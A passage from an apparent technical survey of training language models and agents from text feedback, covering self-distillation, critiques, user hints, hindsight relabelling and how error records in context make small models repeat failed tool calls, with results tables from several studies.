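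The model did not learn from error messages alone, though. When at least one attempt at a problem succeeded, the training program could show the model that solution while it went through its failures. A solution is closer to a prescription for that one problem. The researchers compared the two:

| Feedback in view | Accuracy with the feedback, before training | Accuracy without it, after training |
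|---|---|---|
| Error messages | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| The model's own correct solution | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |

Adding error messages to solutions made no difference to what the model could do with the feedback in front of it, and almost six points' difference to what it learned. The likely reason is that SDPO's standard prompt includes the error message only when no correct solution is available. On such a problem a description seldom leads straight to a correct program, but it is the only thing there to learn from. Error messages alone did no better than GRPO, although those runs were also shorter. (Putting the failed attempt itself into the prompt as well lowered the final result to 44.5%.)

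When a task provides no comments, SDPO can use correct attempts as the only feedback. On science questions and tool use, it averaged 70.2%, against 66.6% for GRPO. Its answers were also less than a third as long as GRPO's on average, with less circling back and repeated calculation.

Hübotter and colleagues also tried the older method of fine-tuning the model on correct answers it wrote after seeing feedback. This reached 42.7% on the programming problems, six points below SDPO. A new answer may use an approach the model would never have started on, while SDPO corrects the model at points it reached in its own attempts.

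### Revisions and predicted critiques

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a problem with the obvious approach, in which a model attempts a task, reads a critique, tries again and is rewarded for both attempts. The second attempts improve, but the first ones hardly do better than with ordinary reinforcement learning, because the model learns to use critiques that users will not supply.

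They tested two remedies. The first trains the model to produce the revision directly from the task, giving each revision more weight the further its reward exceeds the average reward of the first attempts. If revisions were compared only with one another, the model would often have nothing to learn from. For example, if 95% of revisions are correct, all eight in a group will be correct about two times in three. They then all earn the same reward, even though the first attempts may still be poor.

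The second remedy trains the model to predict the critique of its own attempt, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. This resembles critique fine-tuning. The model trains directly on the words of the comment, so it can learn from them without first working out a correction.

An eight-billion-parameter Llama model was the learner and a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters wrote the critiques. These are the results on first attempts, with no critique in view:

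| Test | Before training | Scores only | Trained on revisions | Trained to predict critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Finding the shortest path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, competition mathematics | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench, story writing (out of 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains are very large on the puzzles but modest in mathematics. For the puzzles, the model was trained and tested on the same narrow kind of problem, and critiques could get it out of unproductive habits such as declaring every problem impossible.

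Song and colleagues tested whether the content of the critiques mattered by replacing them with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. Training on revisions then worked much less well. This agrees with the previous section's comparisons of verdicts and critiques, but it has the same weakness, since the critic was about thirty times the size of the learner and may have passed on some of its knowledge.

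### Verdicts and hints from users

In everyday use, feedback comes in whatever form people happen to give it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, trained an agent on its users' replies. The agent ran in OpenClaw, software that lets a language model do tasks on a person's computer. A judge model extracted up to two signals from each reply:

- The evaluative signal is a vote of +1, 0 or −1 on the agent's last action. "Thanks, looks good" is a +1, and asking the same question again suggests a −1.
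- The directive signal is a hint about how the action should have differed, as in "you should have checked the file first". The agent's model goes through its action again with the hint in view, and self-distillation does the rest.

"Directive" is broader than "prescriptive" here because it includes error messages that point to a particular line. The judge rewrites such a message as a hint, so the comparison is between a verdict and a hint, whatever kind of feedback the hint came from.

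Another model played three users who gave the agent school mathematics to work on. Each had a preference that the opening message did not mention. Wang and colleagues counted the sessions until the agent's first reply met the preference three times in a row:

| Simulated user | Preference | Both signals | Evaluative only | Directive only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Homework that does not look AI-written | 11.6 | 15.4 | 30.8 |
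| Teaching assistant | Grading of at least 100 tokens | 8.2 | 12.0 | 34.0 |
| Teacher | Warm phrases such as "well done!" | 11.4 | 14.8 | 24.4 |
| Average | | 10.3 | 14.1 | 29.7 |

The hints contain more information than the votes, yet using them alone took twice as long, partly because they are rare. Every reply the judge scores produces a vote, but only some replies contain a correction that the judge can turn into a hint.

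The other reason is instability. A hint can drastically change some of the model's predictions, including those for tokens unrelated to the complaint, and training then copies all of these changes. Wang and colleagues limited the size of the changes. They also generated several candidate hints and chose the one whose likely next tokens overlapped most with the model's own. In a run with a 32-billion-parameter model, using both signals averaged about 12.4 sessions with hints chosen this way and 16.1 with hints chosen at random, which was no better than the 15.8 for votes alone.

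Hints may also be at a disadvantage because this measure required the agent to satisfy the user three times in a row. A satisfied user gives no correction, so training on hints alone never reinforces a good reply, whereas training on votes does.

Frans, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, give a useful check on these explanations, because their hints were not rare. Working at Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, and at UC Berkeley, they wrote one fixed instruction for each of several style criteria. They inserted it whenever a coding agent failed that criterion, just before the step where it failed. The figures are the shares of rollouts (complete runs of the agent) that met each criterion:

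| Criterion | Rewards only | Hints only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes a table | 0% | 77% | 85% |
| Suggests further work | 20% | 44% | 85% |
| Reports the commands it ran | 0% | 1% | 64% |
| Solves the coding task | 33% | 30% | 33% |

Hints alone did better than rewards alone on these three style criteria. The unaided agent never produced a table, so there were no tables to reward, while a hint could make one likely straight away. Hints alone were still unreliable. When the researchers used them to ask for a status report in verse at every step, the agent learned to write the poems but did not keep it up, and its coding got worse. Adding a reward for the poems fixed most of this, so hints seem to be good for starting a new behaviour and rewards for maintaining it.

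The OpenClaw result covers only a narrow form of "learning from users". The users were simulated, the main agent had only four billion parameters, and each preference was a surface feature that a simple rule could check. A memory tool that stored notes about the users, without changing any weights, needed 14.5 sessions. When each user had a separate agent, the memory tool and the combined signals both needed about 15 sessions.

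### Learning from what an action caused

Agents get plenty of automatic feedback from the software they use, such as a shop's database returning "no matching order" or a program printing an error. This output shows what an action caused but doesn't name a better one. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, found that self-distillation with this kind of feedback improves agents surprisingly little. They used τ-bench Retail, in which an agent handles customer-service requests with a shop's tools, and AppWorld, in which it writes code to complete tasks across several apps. On τ-bench Retail, the self-distillation method SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's success rate only from 35.7% to 36.8%.

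In addition to self-distillation, the SELF method trains the model to predict what the environment will return after each action. The model receives no scores and no information about whether the task succeeded.

| Method | τ-bench, 4B model | τ-bench, 8B model | AppWorld, 4B model | AppWorld, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.2% | 35.7% | 16.7% | 22.6% |
| SDPO, raw consequences | 30.4% | 36.8% | 20.2% | 25.0% |
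| GRPO, rewards for success | 33.3% | 39.1% | 28.6% | 32.1% |
| SELF, raw consequences | 38.7% | 43.2% | 32.1% | 35.7% |

In an ablation (a test with one part removed), the 4B model trained without the prediction target succeeded on 29.4% of the customer-service tasks, and the version of it that could see the feedback succeeded on 30.1%. Seeing the feedback raised the success rate by less than one percentage point, so self-distillation had almost no improvement to train into the model. With the prediction target, the success rates were 38.7% without feedback and 46.7% with it. A model that has learned what its actions lead to can apparently infer much more from seeing a consequence.

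When Guo and colleagues removed self-distillation instead, leaving only prediction, the success rate fell to 20.1%, below that of the untrained model. An agent can know that a search will return nothing without knowing what to search for. Beginner golfers had much the same trouble with replays of their own strokes.

More information did not always help either. When the researchers also gave SDPO the correct outcome of each task and told it whether the attempt had succeeded, the 4B model fell from 30.4% to 22.5% and the 8B model from 36.8% to 30.6%, leaving both worse than before training. Guo and colleagues do not establish why. Predictions made with the answer in view may depend on facts the agent won't have when it works alone, so that copying them teaches it to act on knowledge it lacks. Song and Zheng draw a similar lesson from other studies, in which showing the model more of a worked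 solution did not reliably help it learn.

### Written hindsight, and where to put it

A second way to get more out of consequences is to have a model explain them first. In *HINT-SD* (Yeo, Choi and colleagues, 2026), the agent's own model read the full record of a failed task and picked out up to three steps that had contributed to the failure. For each one, it wrote why the step was wrong and what the agent should have done, so the comments combined description, reason and instruction. Self-distillation then changed only the model's predictions at those steps.

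The 4B model's average success rates on two benchmarks, AppWorld and the function-calling test BFCL, were:

| Training | BFCL | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 6.0% |
| GRPO | 31.6% | 7.5% |
| SDPO | 30.8% | 9.7% |
| HINT-SD with raw environment output | 36.3% | 15.9% |
| HINT-SD with comments by the model itself | 41.9% | 18.5% |
| HINT-SD with comments by a stronger model | 48.6% | 20.8% |

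Written comments beat raw output on both benchmarks, even when the model being trained wrote them itself. In that case the comments could not contain facts the model lacked, so the benefit must come from reading the whole record and working out what went wrong. These figures don't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the proposed fix, since every comment was meant to include both.

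The placement of a comment also mattered, because failures often become visible long after their cause. An agent analysing the back-pain trial might delete incomplete rows when it loads the data, then report misleading percentages ten steps later. A comment on the final step would correct the report but not the loading mistake. Yeo and colleagues gave an untrained agent the same comment either at the start of a task or just before the faulty step. On BFCL, the comment raised the success rate by 2.7 percentage points when given at the start and by 8.7 when given just before the faulty step. On AppWorld, the gains were 0.4 and 2.2 points.

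The faulty steps were spread throughout the tasks, with over a third in the first three turns and nearly a fifth in the ninth or later. OpenClaw-RL comments on every turn, so it covers all of these steps, but it judges each action by what happened immediately afterwards. In this comparison it reached 28.3% and 7.7%, and each training step took more than twice as long.

### Tests on new tasks

Most of these results come from testing the model on the kind of task it practised. SDPO's programming test appears to use the same 131 problems for training and testing, with half of the test cases held back during training. SELF was tested on new tasks from the same two benchmarks, and OpenClaw-RL on new sessions with the same users. Hübotter and colleagues and Guo and colleagues also ran general tests of knowledge and instruction-following, but those check whether the model has forgotten anything.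 Models trained with SDPO lost an average of 1.1 points across four of these tests, and those trained with SELF lost almost nothing.

Song and colleagues came closer to testing transfer by evaluating models trained on LitBench's stories on WritingBench, which includes many other kinds of writing. Models trained on revisions scored 6.71 out of 10 and those trained to predict critiques scored 6.39, compared with 5.92 for ordinary reinforcement learning. The advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning shrank from about two points on LitBench to less than one on WritingBench.

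The strongest evidence is from Ye and colleagues. Their "coach" model reads an answer and a list of criteria, and writes advice meant to apply to similar tasks. After a dull chapter of a Morocco travel guide, for example, the advice was to ground abstract claims in concrete details, because vague summaries fail to engage readers. Self-distillation then trains the model to answer as it would with that advice in view. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on real users' requests and tested it on four collections of open-ended tasks it had not practised:

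| Test | Before training | Scores from the same criteria | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 34.5 | 37.3 | 40.0 |
| WildBench | 17.6 | 18.4 | 21.8 |
| Arena Hard | 29.1 | 30.5 | 31.0 |
| Creative writing | 73.8 | 74.3 | 76.0 |

On the requests used in training, however, the model trained on scores had improved more. Some of what it learned evidently raised its score on those requests without improving its answers to other requests. When GPT-4o gave the feedback instead of Qwen3-8B, the model trained on scores also did slightly better on AlpacaEval than the one trained on advice.

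Ye and colleagues also varied what the model had in view during self-distillation, using a smaller model with 1.7 billion parameters. The first column gives its score on new requests from the same collection, and the second its accuracy at following precise instructions about format, which it had not practised:

| In view | New requests | Format instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 64.8 | 68.0 |
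| One of ten fixed instructions, such as "Improve factual accuracy" | 66.3 | 68.5 |
| The full critique of the answer | 67.9 | 64.6 |
| The criteria alone | 68.1 | 65.6 |
| General advice | 68.6 | 68.8 |

The fixed instructions and the advice are both prescriptive, but among the trained models, the fixed instructions came last on new requests and the advice came first. The content of the feedback evidently mattered more than whether it was prescriptive.

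The critiques did nearly as well on new requests but damaged the model's ability to follow format instructions. Ye and colleagues think that a model that sees a critique starts to write like a critic, and that training copies this along with the improvement. Song and Zheng report a related result in mathematics, where raw records of past attempts lowered performance but lessons extracted from them raised it. However, general advice differs from a critique in both breadth and form, and Ye and colleagues did not test the critique version on the four unfamiliar collections.

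## Agents trained on descriptions of their own actions

Suppose a robot is asked to fetch a red cup and brings back a blue one. The methods in the previous section would use a comment on this failure to change what the robot does when someone asks for the red cup. With relabelling, the training program instead changes the request to "Fetch the blue cup" and stores the robot's movements as a successful demonstration of it. The robot then learns from a description of what it did, without a score or a correction.

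An older method, hindsight experience replay, also changed the goal after an attempt, but it needed a reward function that could score any attempt against any goal. *Interactive Learning from Activity Description* (Nguyen, Misra and colleagues, 2021) removed that requirement by asking a teacher to describe each attempt in words.

### From a failed request to a correct example

Their procedure repeats four steps:

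1. The agent receives a request, such as "Turn right, walk to the kitchen."
2. It acts, and ends up in the bedroom.
3. The teacher describes the route in the form of a request: "Turn right, walk to the bedroom."
4. The training program stores the description with the agent's actions, and adjusts the agent to make those actions more likely in response to that description.

Training increases the sum of log π(a | s, d) over the steps of the route, where a is the action the agent took, s is the situation it was in, and d is the teacher's description. The original request doesn't appear in the formula and matters only because it influenced where the agent went. The agent can still get better at reaching the kitchen, because it has learned what "turn right" and "walk to" mean and can combine them with "kitchen" once a later description contains that word.

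The teacher's sentence is phrased as an instruction, but it describes what the agent has already done. It doesn't indicate whether the route was right or what would have been better.

This is why the teacher needn't be able to do the task. In imitation learning, the usual alternative, the teacher has to give the correct action at each point in terms of the agent's own controls. For a robot, that can mean learning to steer it, while almost anyone can say that it went to the bedroom. In Nguyen and colleagues' second task, the agent edited words by writing regular expressions, a compact code for text patterns that the teacher didn't know. The teacher saw only the words before and after the edit. When "embolden" became "emboldec", it described the change as "replace all n with c". "Replace the last letter with c" would fit that pair equally well, so the teacher looked at several words changed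 by the same edit. If the edit also turns "now" into "cow", the second description is wrong.

The table compares the agents on new requests. The last two columns show how many teacher responses each agent needed to reach 30% success in navigation and 85% in word editing.

| Feedback | Navigation | Word editing | Responses, navigation | Responses, word editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct actions | 32.0% | 93.0% | 45,000 | 118,000 |
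| Descriptions | 31.9% | 89.0% | 406,000 | 573,000 |
| Success or failure | 20.5% | 0.0% | not reached | not reached |
| A graded score | 11.3% | 0.0% | not reached | not reached |

The agent trained on descriptions performed almost as well as the one trained on correct actions, but it needed five to nine times as many descriptions as the other needed actions. The agent trained on scores did much worse, and in word editing it never learned to write a valid expression. All the agents started from random weights, so the one trained on descriptions also had to learn English. A language model already knows English and would presumably need far fewer descriptions.

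The teachers were models trained on requests that people had written. When an agent came close to the right result, the teacher returned one of the human-written requests. Otherwise it returned a machine-written description or nothing. The quality of the feedback therefore rose with the agent's success, which might not happen with a human teacher.

### Doing something worth describing

An untrained agent wanders, so descriptions of what it does don't resemble the instructions people give. Nguyen and colleagues therefore drew some of the early attempts from a separate program that produced plausible ones. Without that program, the agent's success rate stayed at 0.0% in navigation and 0.2% in word editing. When all the attempts came from the program, the rates were 29.4% and 55.7%. A mixture that shifted gradually towards the agent's own attempts reached 32.0% and 88.0%.

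In *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback*, Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire (2024) proved that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid a long search. They imagined an agent with K possible responses and a teacher who describes each response as either A or B. For all but one response, the teacher's choice is a coin toss. The remaining response is described as A slightly more often, so it is the best answer to request A. The description of one response doesn't help the agent judge any other, so the agent has to try them all repeatedly. The reward it loses over T rounds grows at least in proportion to √(K × T), so four times as many responses doubles this minimum loss.

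A robot has an enormous number of possible routes, so the method would be hopeless if descriptions were always this uninformative. But similar routes usually get similar descriptions. Misra and colleagues give an algorithm for teachers whose descriptions follow a simple enough pattern, and its loss doesn't depend on the number of possible responses. The algorithm assumes that the agent already has a good representation of which responses are alike.

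### Good and bad answers side by side

Many language model failures demonstrate how to do something nobody wants. For example, a summary of the back-pain trial that omits the dropouts does exactly what the request "Summarize this trial and leave out the dropouts" asks for. Training on that pair teaches the model to omit dropouts when asked. This helps with ordinary requests only if the model also learns from the contrast with better summaries.

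Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, trained a model on text that contrasted better and worse answers. An example might contain a question, a poor answer labelled "Bad" and a better one labelled "Good". Other examples used phrases such as "a good summary" and "a worse summary". The model learned to predict the answers but not the labels. The two answers were often similar, so the researchers randomly hid up to 5% of the earlier text to keep the model from copying most of one answer from the other. After training, a user can include "Good" in the prompt to request the better kind of answer.

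Seventy-five people compared summaries by the resulting model with those from other methods. The figures are averages over accuracy, coherence and coverage:

| Compared with | Preferred Chain of Hindsight | Preferred the other | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on good answers only | 44.0% | 28.2% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on single answers with labels | 42.3% | 29.6% | 28.2% |
| Reinforcement learning from human preferences | 45.3% | 30.8% | 24.0% |

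The second row is the most informative, since both methods used labels and could learn from bad answers. The main difference was that Chain of Hindsight showed the model more than one answer at a time, so the comparison seems to have helped. Chain of Hindsight needs a fairly capable model, though, and small models did slightly worse with it than with ordinary fine-tuning.

Despite its name, Chain of Hindsight provides little evidence about descriptive feedback, because labels such as "Bad" are verdicts. The researchers also tested whether fuller phrases improved on these labels. People had no preference in 74% of comparisons, favoured the model trained with the phrases in about 15%, and favoured the one trained without them in about 11%. But the phrases came from templates filled in according to people's ratings, so a phrase like "A worse summary" still judges the summary without describing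 it.

### Five types of comment on one task

A direct comparison of description and prescription needs a task in which the experimenter can change the feedback and leave everything else alone. LLF-Bench provides several. Cheng and colleagues divide its feedback into five types, illustrated here for a robot that has gone east when the red cup is in the kitchen to the north:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
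| Reward | "You've received a reward of 0." |
| Past, positive | "Leaving the bedroom was right, because the cup isn't there." |
| Past, negative | "Going east was a mistake, because it took you away from the kitchen." |
| Future, positive | "Go back and take the north door." |
| Future, negative | "Don't go any further east." |

They equate comments on the past with descriptive feedback and comments on the future with imperatives. Six of the eight task sets support all five types of feedback, and an experimenter can switch on any combination. The software rewords each comment at random so an agent can't rely on fixed wording. Agents learning from language do not see the numerical reward.

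A fair experiment could give one group of agents only comments on the past and another only comments on the future, then test both without any comments. Cheng and colleagues provided the means to run this experiment but did not report results for each type of comment. Comments on the past include a verdict and usually a reason, so an advantage for them might come from either. Comments on the future differ in how much information they give, because a positive one names the right move while a negative one only rules out a wrong move.

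In *The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers*, Nie, Kolobov and colleagues (2024) used LLF-Bench to compare feedback with and without a direction for change. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to find the two numbers that gave a hidden formula its lowest value. Non-directional feedback identified which number to change, and directional feedback also specified whether to raise or lower it. The models did much better with directional feedback.

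A description can also imply which way to change something. "This coffee is too hot for me" implies that the speaker wants it cooler, while "the temperature is not quite right" leaves open whether to heat it or cool it.

### Comments on the past against guidance for the next move

The most direct comparison of the two kinds of feedback is by Xi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained small models to choose actions in four simulated environments:

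| Environment | Task | Comment on the past | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HomeGrid | Find and move objects in a house | "You have gone to the wrong direction." | "Turn back." |
| ALFWorld | Household tasks described in text | "You made a mistake by taking the bad action" (named) | "Take" (the named action) "in the next step." |
| Messenger | Deliver a message and avoid enemies | "You are too close to the enemy." | "Go" (a direction) "to dodge the enemy." |
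| MetaWorld | Handle tools with a robot arm | "You are making mistakes for not opening your gripper." | "It's time to grasp the wrench now." |

The agents learned from recorded episodes. An expert program with access to a good solution played each task, with random errors in 10–20% of its moves so that the recordings included mistakes and recoveries. Another program compared each move with the expert's choice to produce a comment on that past move, and turned the expert's next choice into guidance. Some agents trained with one kind of comment, some with both and some with neither. For another group, GPT-4 reworded each standard comment in 70 to 200 ways.

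Across the four environments, the average score was 37.95% without comments, 47.81% with both kinds and 57.95% with both kinds in varied wording. Rewording the comments therefore added as much as introducing them had. Xi and colleagues give exact scores for each kind of comment in HomeGrid, where finishing a task earns 1 and some partial steps earn 0.5:

| Comments during training | Tested with the same kind | Tested with GPT-4's comments |
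|---|---|---|
| None | 0.235 | 0.212 |
| Past only | 0.260 | 0.246 |
| Guidance only | 0.305 | 0.262 |
| Both | 0.325 | 0.285 |
| Both, varied wording | 0.472 | 0.442 |

Guidance beat comments on the past by only 0.016 in the main test, where GPT-4 had the content of both kinds of comment and chose what to tell the agent. In ALFWorld and MetaWorld, as in HomeGrid, agents trained with both kinds did better than those trained with either alone. Comments generally helped, but in Messenger, agents trained with one kind in fixed wording did worse than the agent trained without comments, apparently because they couldn't interpret GPT-4's more varied sentences. When the wording in training was varied, agents trained with either kind alone did better than the agent trained without comments.

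Another HomeGrid experiment shows when a comment on the past is useful. The researchers put agents in the same position, made them commit a particular mistake, and compared what they did next with the expert's choice:

| Mistake | Agent without comments | Agent with comments on the past |
|---|---|---|
| Moving in the opposite direction | 37.6% | 46.2% |
| Picking up instead of dropping, or the reverse | 37.4% | 41.8% |
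| Using the wrong method to open a bin | 23.5% | 24.8% |

Learning that an action was wrong is less informative when there are more alternatives. If turning left was wrong, turning right is probably correct, but an agent might open a bin by pressing a pedal, lifting the lid or grasping it, so ruling out one method still leaves two. Xu and colleagues found the same limit in their analysis of reasoning steps.

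### New tasks, missing comments and false ones

Xi and colleagues next tested how well the trained agents adapted to a new task after receiving 5, 10 or 20 recorded episodes of it. In HomeGrid they had to clean up, in ALFWorld to heat an object and put it away, and in MetaWorld to use a hammer after practising with a wrench. In Messenger they had to visit the goal before collecting the message, the reverse of what they had learned. Agents trained with both kinds of comment needed only 5 or 10 episodes to perform roughly as well as the others did with 20.

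These are the Messenger scores after 20 episodes, with varied wording throughout:

| Comments in the original training | Same kind during adaptation and testing | Both kinds during adaptation and testing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.323 | 0.270 |
| Past only | 0.450 | 0.378 |
| Guidance only | 0.512 | 0.464 |
| Both | 0.623 | 0.608 |

The last column comes from the main experiment, in which every agent adapted with both kinds of comment, so it compares only the effects of earlier training. Agents trained on comments about the past had 20 episodes to learn to follow guidance, which agents trained on guidance could already do. The middle column avoids this problem, but guidance gives the expert's next move, so an agent that receives it during the test can score well by following it, whatever the agent has learned about Messenger.

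Removing the comments at test time can show whether agents learned from them or only did better while receiving them. Xi and colleagues ran this test on agents trained with both feedback on past actions and guidance on future ones, in varied wording. Without comments, these agents did about as well as agents that had never had any, and better in some environments. The researchers conclude that the agents did not rely too heavily on comments. But where the scores were only equal, the agents had lost the whole advantage the comments gave them. The researchers did not report the same test for agents trained on only one kind of comment, so the experiment can't show which kind leads to better retention.

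When every comment was irrelevant, redundant or misleading, the same agents still did about as well as agents trained without language, or better, so they evidently did not obey everything they were told. When the comments were accurate, the agents' scores rose steadily as comments became more frequent. Comments improved efficiency most on tasks of moderate difficulty and hardly at all on very easy or very hard ones.

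### Learning to foresee what hindsight would reveal

The guidance in these experiments came from an expert that knew what to do next. An agent working alone has no such expert, but it might learn to anticipate its own mistakes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Retrospection Distillation*, train a model to do this in three steps:

1. The model attempts a task, and a program checks the result.
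2. Looking only at the task and its setting, the model predicts what could go wrong if the attempt failed, or what knowledge the task requires if it succeeded.
3. Self-distillation improves that prediction, using the finished attempt, the correct answer and any notes on the error as the feedback.

For the back-pain trial, a useful prediction would be "The percentages may count only the people who stayed." Training improves such predictions directly, whereas the self-distillation methods in the previous section improve the summary. Since the same model writes both, better predictions could lead to better summaries even if the model never writes out its predictions while summarizing.

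The researchers added this training to several existing methods and gave it a small weight. The table shows success rates or scores, in percent, for models with four and nine billion parameters when the added training used only predictions of what could go wrong. ALFWorld tests models on household tasks in unfamiliar settings, and WebShop tests them on online shopping.

| Training | ALFWorld, 4B | ALFWorld, 9B | WebShop, 4B | WebShop, 9B | Mathematics, 4B | Mathematics, 9B |
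|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 67.8 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 78.1 | 46.2 | 55.1 |
| GRPO with foresight | 71.0 | 78.3 | 83.1 | 84.2 | 56.3 | 64.6 |
| Self-distillation | 52.9 | 73.9 | 85.9 | 91.8 | 41.8 | 39.7 |
| Self-distillation with foresight | 66.6 | 77.1 | 87.5 | 88.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 |

Foresight helped in 11 of the 12 comparisons. In the self-distillation runs, however, the researchers also changed the information the model saw when it reassessed its own actions, so those gains can't be attributed to foresight alone.

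Unlike GRPO, the method can also learn when every attempt fails. When a two-billion-parameter model was learning to program, 98% of the groups of attempts had identical scores, and GRPO ended at 0.0% success. With foresight added, the model reached 60.6% during training. The comparison gave the foresight method more information than GRPO, because hindsight included the correct answer, which GRPO used only for marking.

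Learning to predict mistakes was generally safer than learning to predict the knowledge a task requires. In mathematics, adding the knowledge predictions brought little or no further benefit and sometimes lowered scores below those of the model trained without foresight. The results for agents were mixed. Adding the knowledge predictions raised the 4B model's ALFWorld score from 71.0% to 75.4% with GRPO, but lowered it from 68.5% to 55.9% with a hybrid of GRPO and self-distillation. Each result comes from a single training run.

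Zhang and colleagues also had four of the trained models write out their predictions before acting. One improved on ALFWorld, from 68.5% to 73.5%, and the other three barely changed. In one task involving two objects, the model wrongly predicted that the destination had limited room, when the limit was on how much the agent could carry. Further training can correct a false prediction like this, but if the model writes it down before acting, the prediction stays in its context for the whole task.

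## Repeated errors and rules applied too widely

An accurate record of a mistake can mislead an agent for as long as it stays in the context, just as a false prediction can. When an agent's action fails, the software that runs the agent usually adds the action and the error message to the context so that the model can avoid repeating the mistake. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) reports that this record made all six small language models tested more likely to repeat the failed action.

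### Corrective gain

Most of the tests took place in a simulated office, where a model finds contacts, sends messages and writes files through tool calls (short lines of code that ask a program to do something). One correct call is `find_contact(name='Dana Bergmann')`. Gumaan introduced a typical error, such as `contact_name` in place of `name`, and measured how probable each model found the faulty call before and after the failure went into the context. The corrective gain, G, is the difference:

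G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, a, o)

Here a is the failed call, C is the context before it, and o is the error message. The gain is positive if the record made the failed call less likely, as intended, and negative if it made the call more likely.

The record contains both the text of the call and the news that it failed. To separate their effects, Gumaan also measured the call's probability after a neutral reply, "Call recorded":

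- Copying term = log π(a | C, a, neutral reply) − log π(a | C)
- Meaning term = log π(a | C, a, o) − log π(a | C, a, neutral reply)
- Copying term + meaning term = −G

For the largest model, a version of SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion parameters, the copying term averaged 11.67 nats (units of natural logarithm) and the meaning term 2.24. They add up to 13.91, so the corrective gain was −13.91. In terms of probability, having the call in the context made the model about 117,000 times as likely to repeat it, and the error message multiplied that by about 9, for a total of about 1.1 million. The total is so large because a call has about 20 tokens, and doubling the probability of each one makes the whole call about a million times as probable.

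The exact faulty call was extremely improbable at first, so it did not become certain. The correct call also became more likely, by 2.30 nats, because it shares most of its tokens with the faulty one. But the faulty call gained 11.61 nats relative to the correct call.

The gain was negative for all six models, which had 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and copying accounted for 83% of the effect. Gumaan also compared the failed call with the correct one and two other wrong ones, and found that the failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54. A model that always picks the most probable next token would have produced exactly the failed call in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it.

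In the second environment, three of the models repaired short Python programs and saw the real error messages. The effect was again roughly one nat per token. Here the meaning term was slightly negative, so the messages steered the models away from the faulty program, but copying had a much larger effect.

Rewriting the error message made no clear difference to repetition, even when the new version named the argument the model should have used. Quoting the failed call in the message, as Python often does with a faulty line, made repetition more likely by a further 0.71 nats. Having three copies of the same failure in the context, rather than one, made repetition more likely by 4.03 nats.

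### Four remedies

Replacing the failed call with a short description removed 76% of the effect in the office tests. The description named the tool and the type of error, such as an unrecognized argument name, but left out the call itself. In program repair, the same replacement made the faulty program less likely than before the attempt. A bare note that attempt 1 had failed worked at least as well in the two models tested with it, so the benefit came from removing the call's text, not from the diagnosis. An instruction not to repeat failed calls raised the probability of a repeat by 0.07 nats, well within chance.

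Gumaan then let one model with 0.5 billion parameters work freely on 24 office tasks, always choosing the most probable token:

| After a failure | Tasks solved | Failed actions that repeated an earlier failure | Runs that ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and the error message | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Keep both and add "do not repeat" | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replace both with a description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
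| Delete the attempt | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Keep both and block exact repeats | 42% | 8% | 12% |

With so few tasks, the drops in repetition from the instruction and the description could both be chance, so the main evidence for the description is the probability measurements. The instruction raised the number of tasks solved, for reasons Gumaan could not identify, but the description and the block did not. Many failures had nothing to do with repetition, since in 18% of its actions the model wrote ordinary prose when it should have made a call.

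Blocking repeated calls also doesn't make a model change its approach. In one task, the agent had to save a converted distance to a file and made the same faulty call five times. When repeats were blocked, it made the same call with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument.

Deleting the attempt did worst, although Yang (2026) had recommended it in *Why Retrying Fails*. In Yang's model, each step has a higher error rate when a failed attempt is still in the context. When the model was fitted to data from coding agents, the rate was 7.1 times as high. An increase from 1% to 7.1% per step would reduce the chance of completing a ten-step task from 90% to 48%. The model also gives a clean retry a fresh chance of succeeding, but an agent that always picks the most probable token will make the same call again when given the same context. Deletion might work much better for agents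 that choose tokens partly at random.

### Describing an error without quoting it

A comment can describe an error without reproducing it. "The summary leaves out the dropout rate" identifies the fault in the trial summary, while pasting it back with the word "wrong" gives the model another copy of the faulty text. Hübotter and colleagues saw a similar drawback in training when they added the failed program to the prompt. But quoting is sometimes necessary. If the fault is one wrong digit, the model may need the text it wrote.

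A prohibition can also repeat the claim it forbids, as in "Don't write that no participants dropped out." Gumaan cites work by Castricato and colleagues (2024), among others, as evidence that naming something in a prompt makes a model more likely to mention it, even when the prompt says to avoid it. The "do not repeat" instruction shows only that a general prohibition did not cancel the effect of a failed call already in the model's context. It did not test the effect of naming the call, because it never named it. A positive instruction, such as "Give the number of dropouts in each group", avoids naming the unwanted claim.

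### What happens in larger models

Within the SmolLM2 family, the total effect fell from 23.92 nats at 135 million parameters to 13.91 at 1.7 billion. The whole improvement came from weaker copying, while the meaning term stayed at about 2.2. A line through all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters. Leaving out one model can move that point to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion, so Gumaan rightly does not treat the 38 billion figure as a forecast.

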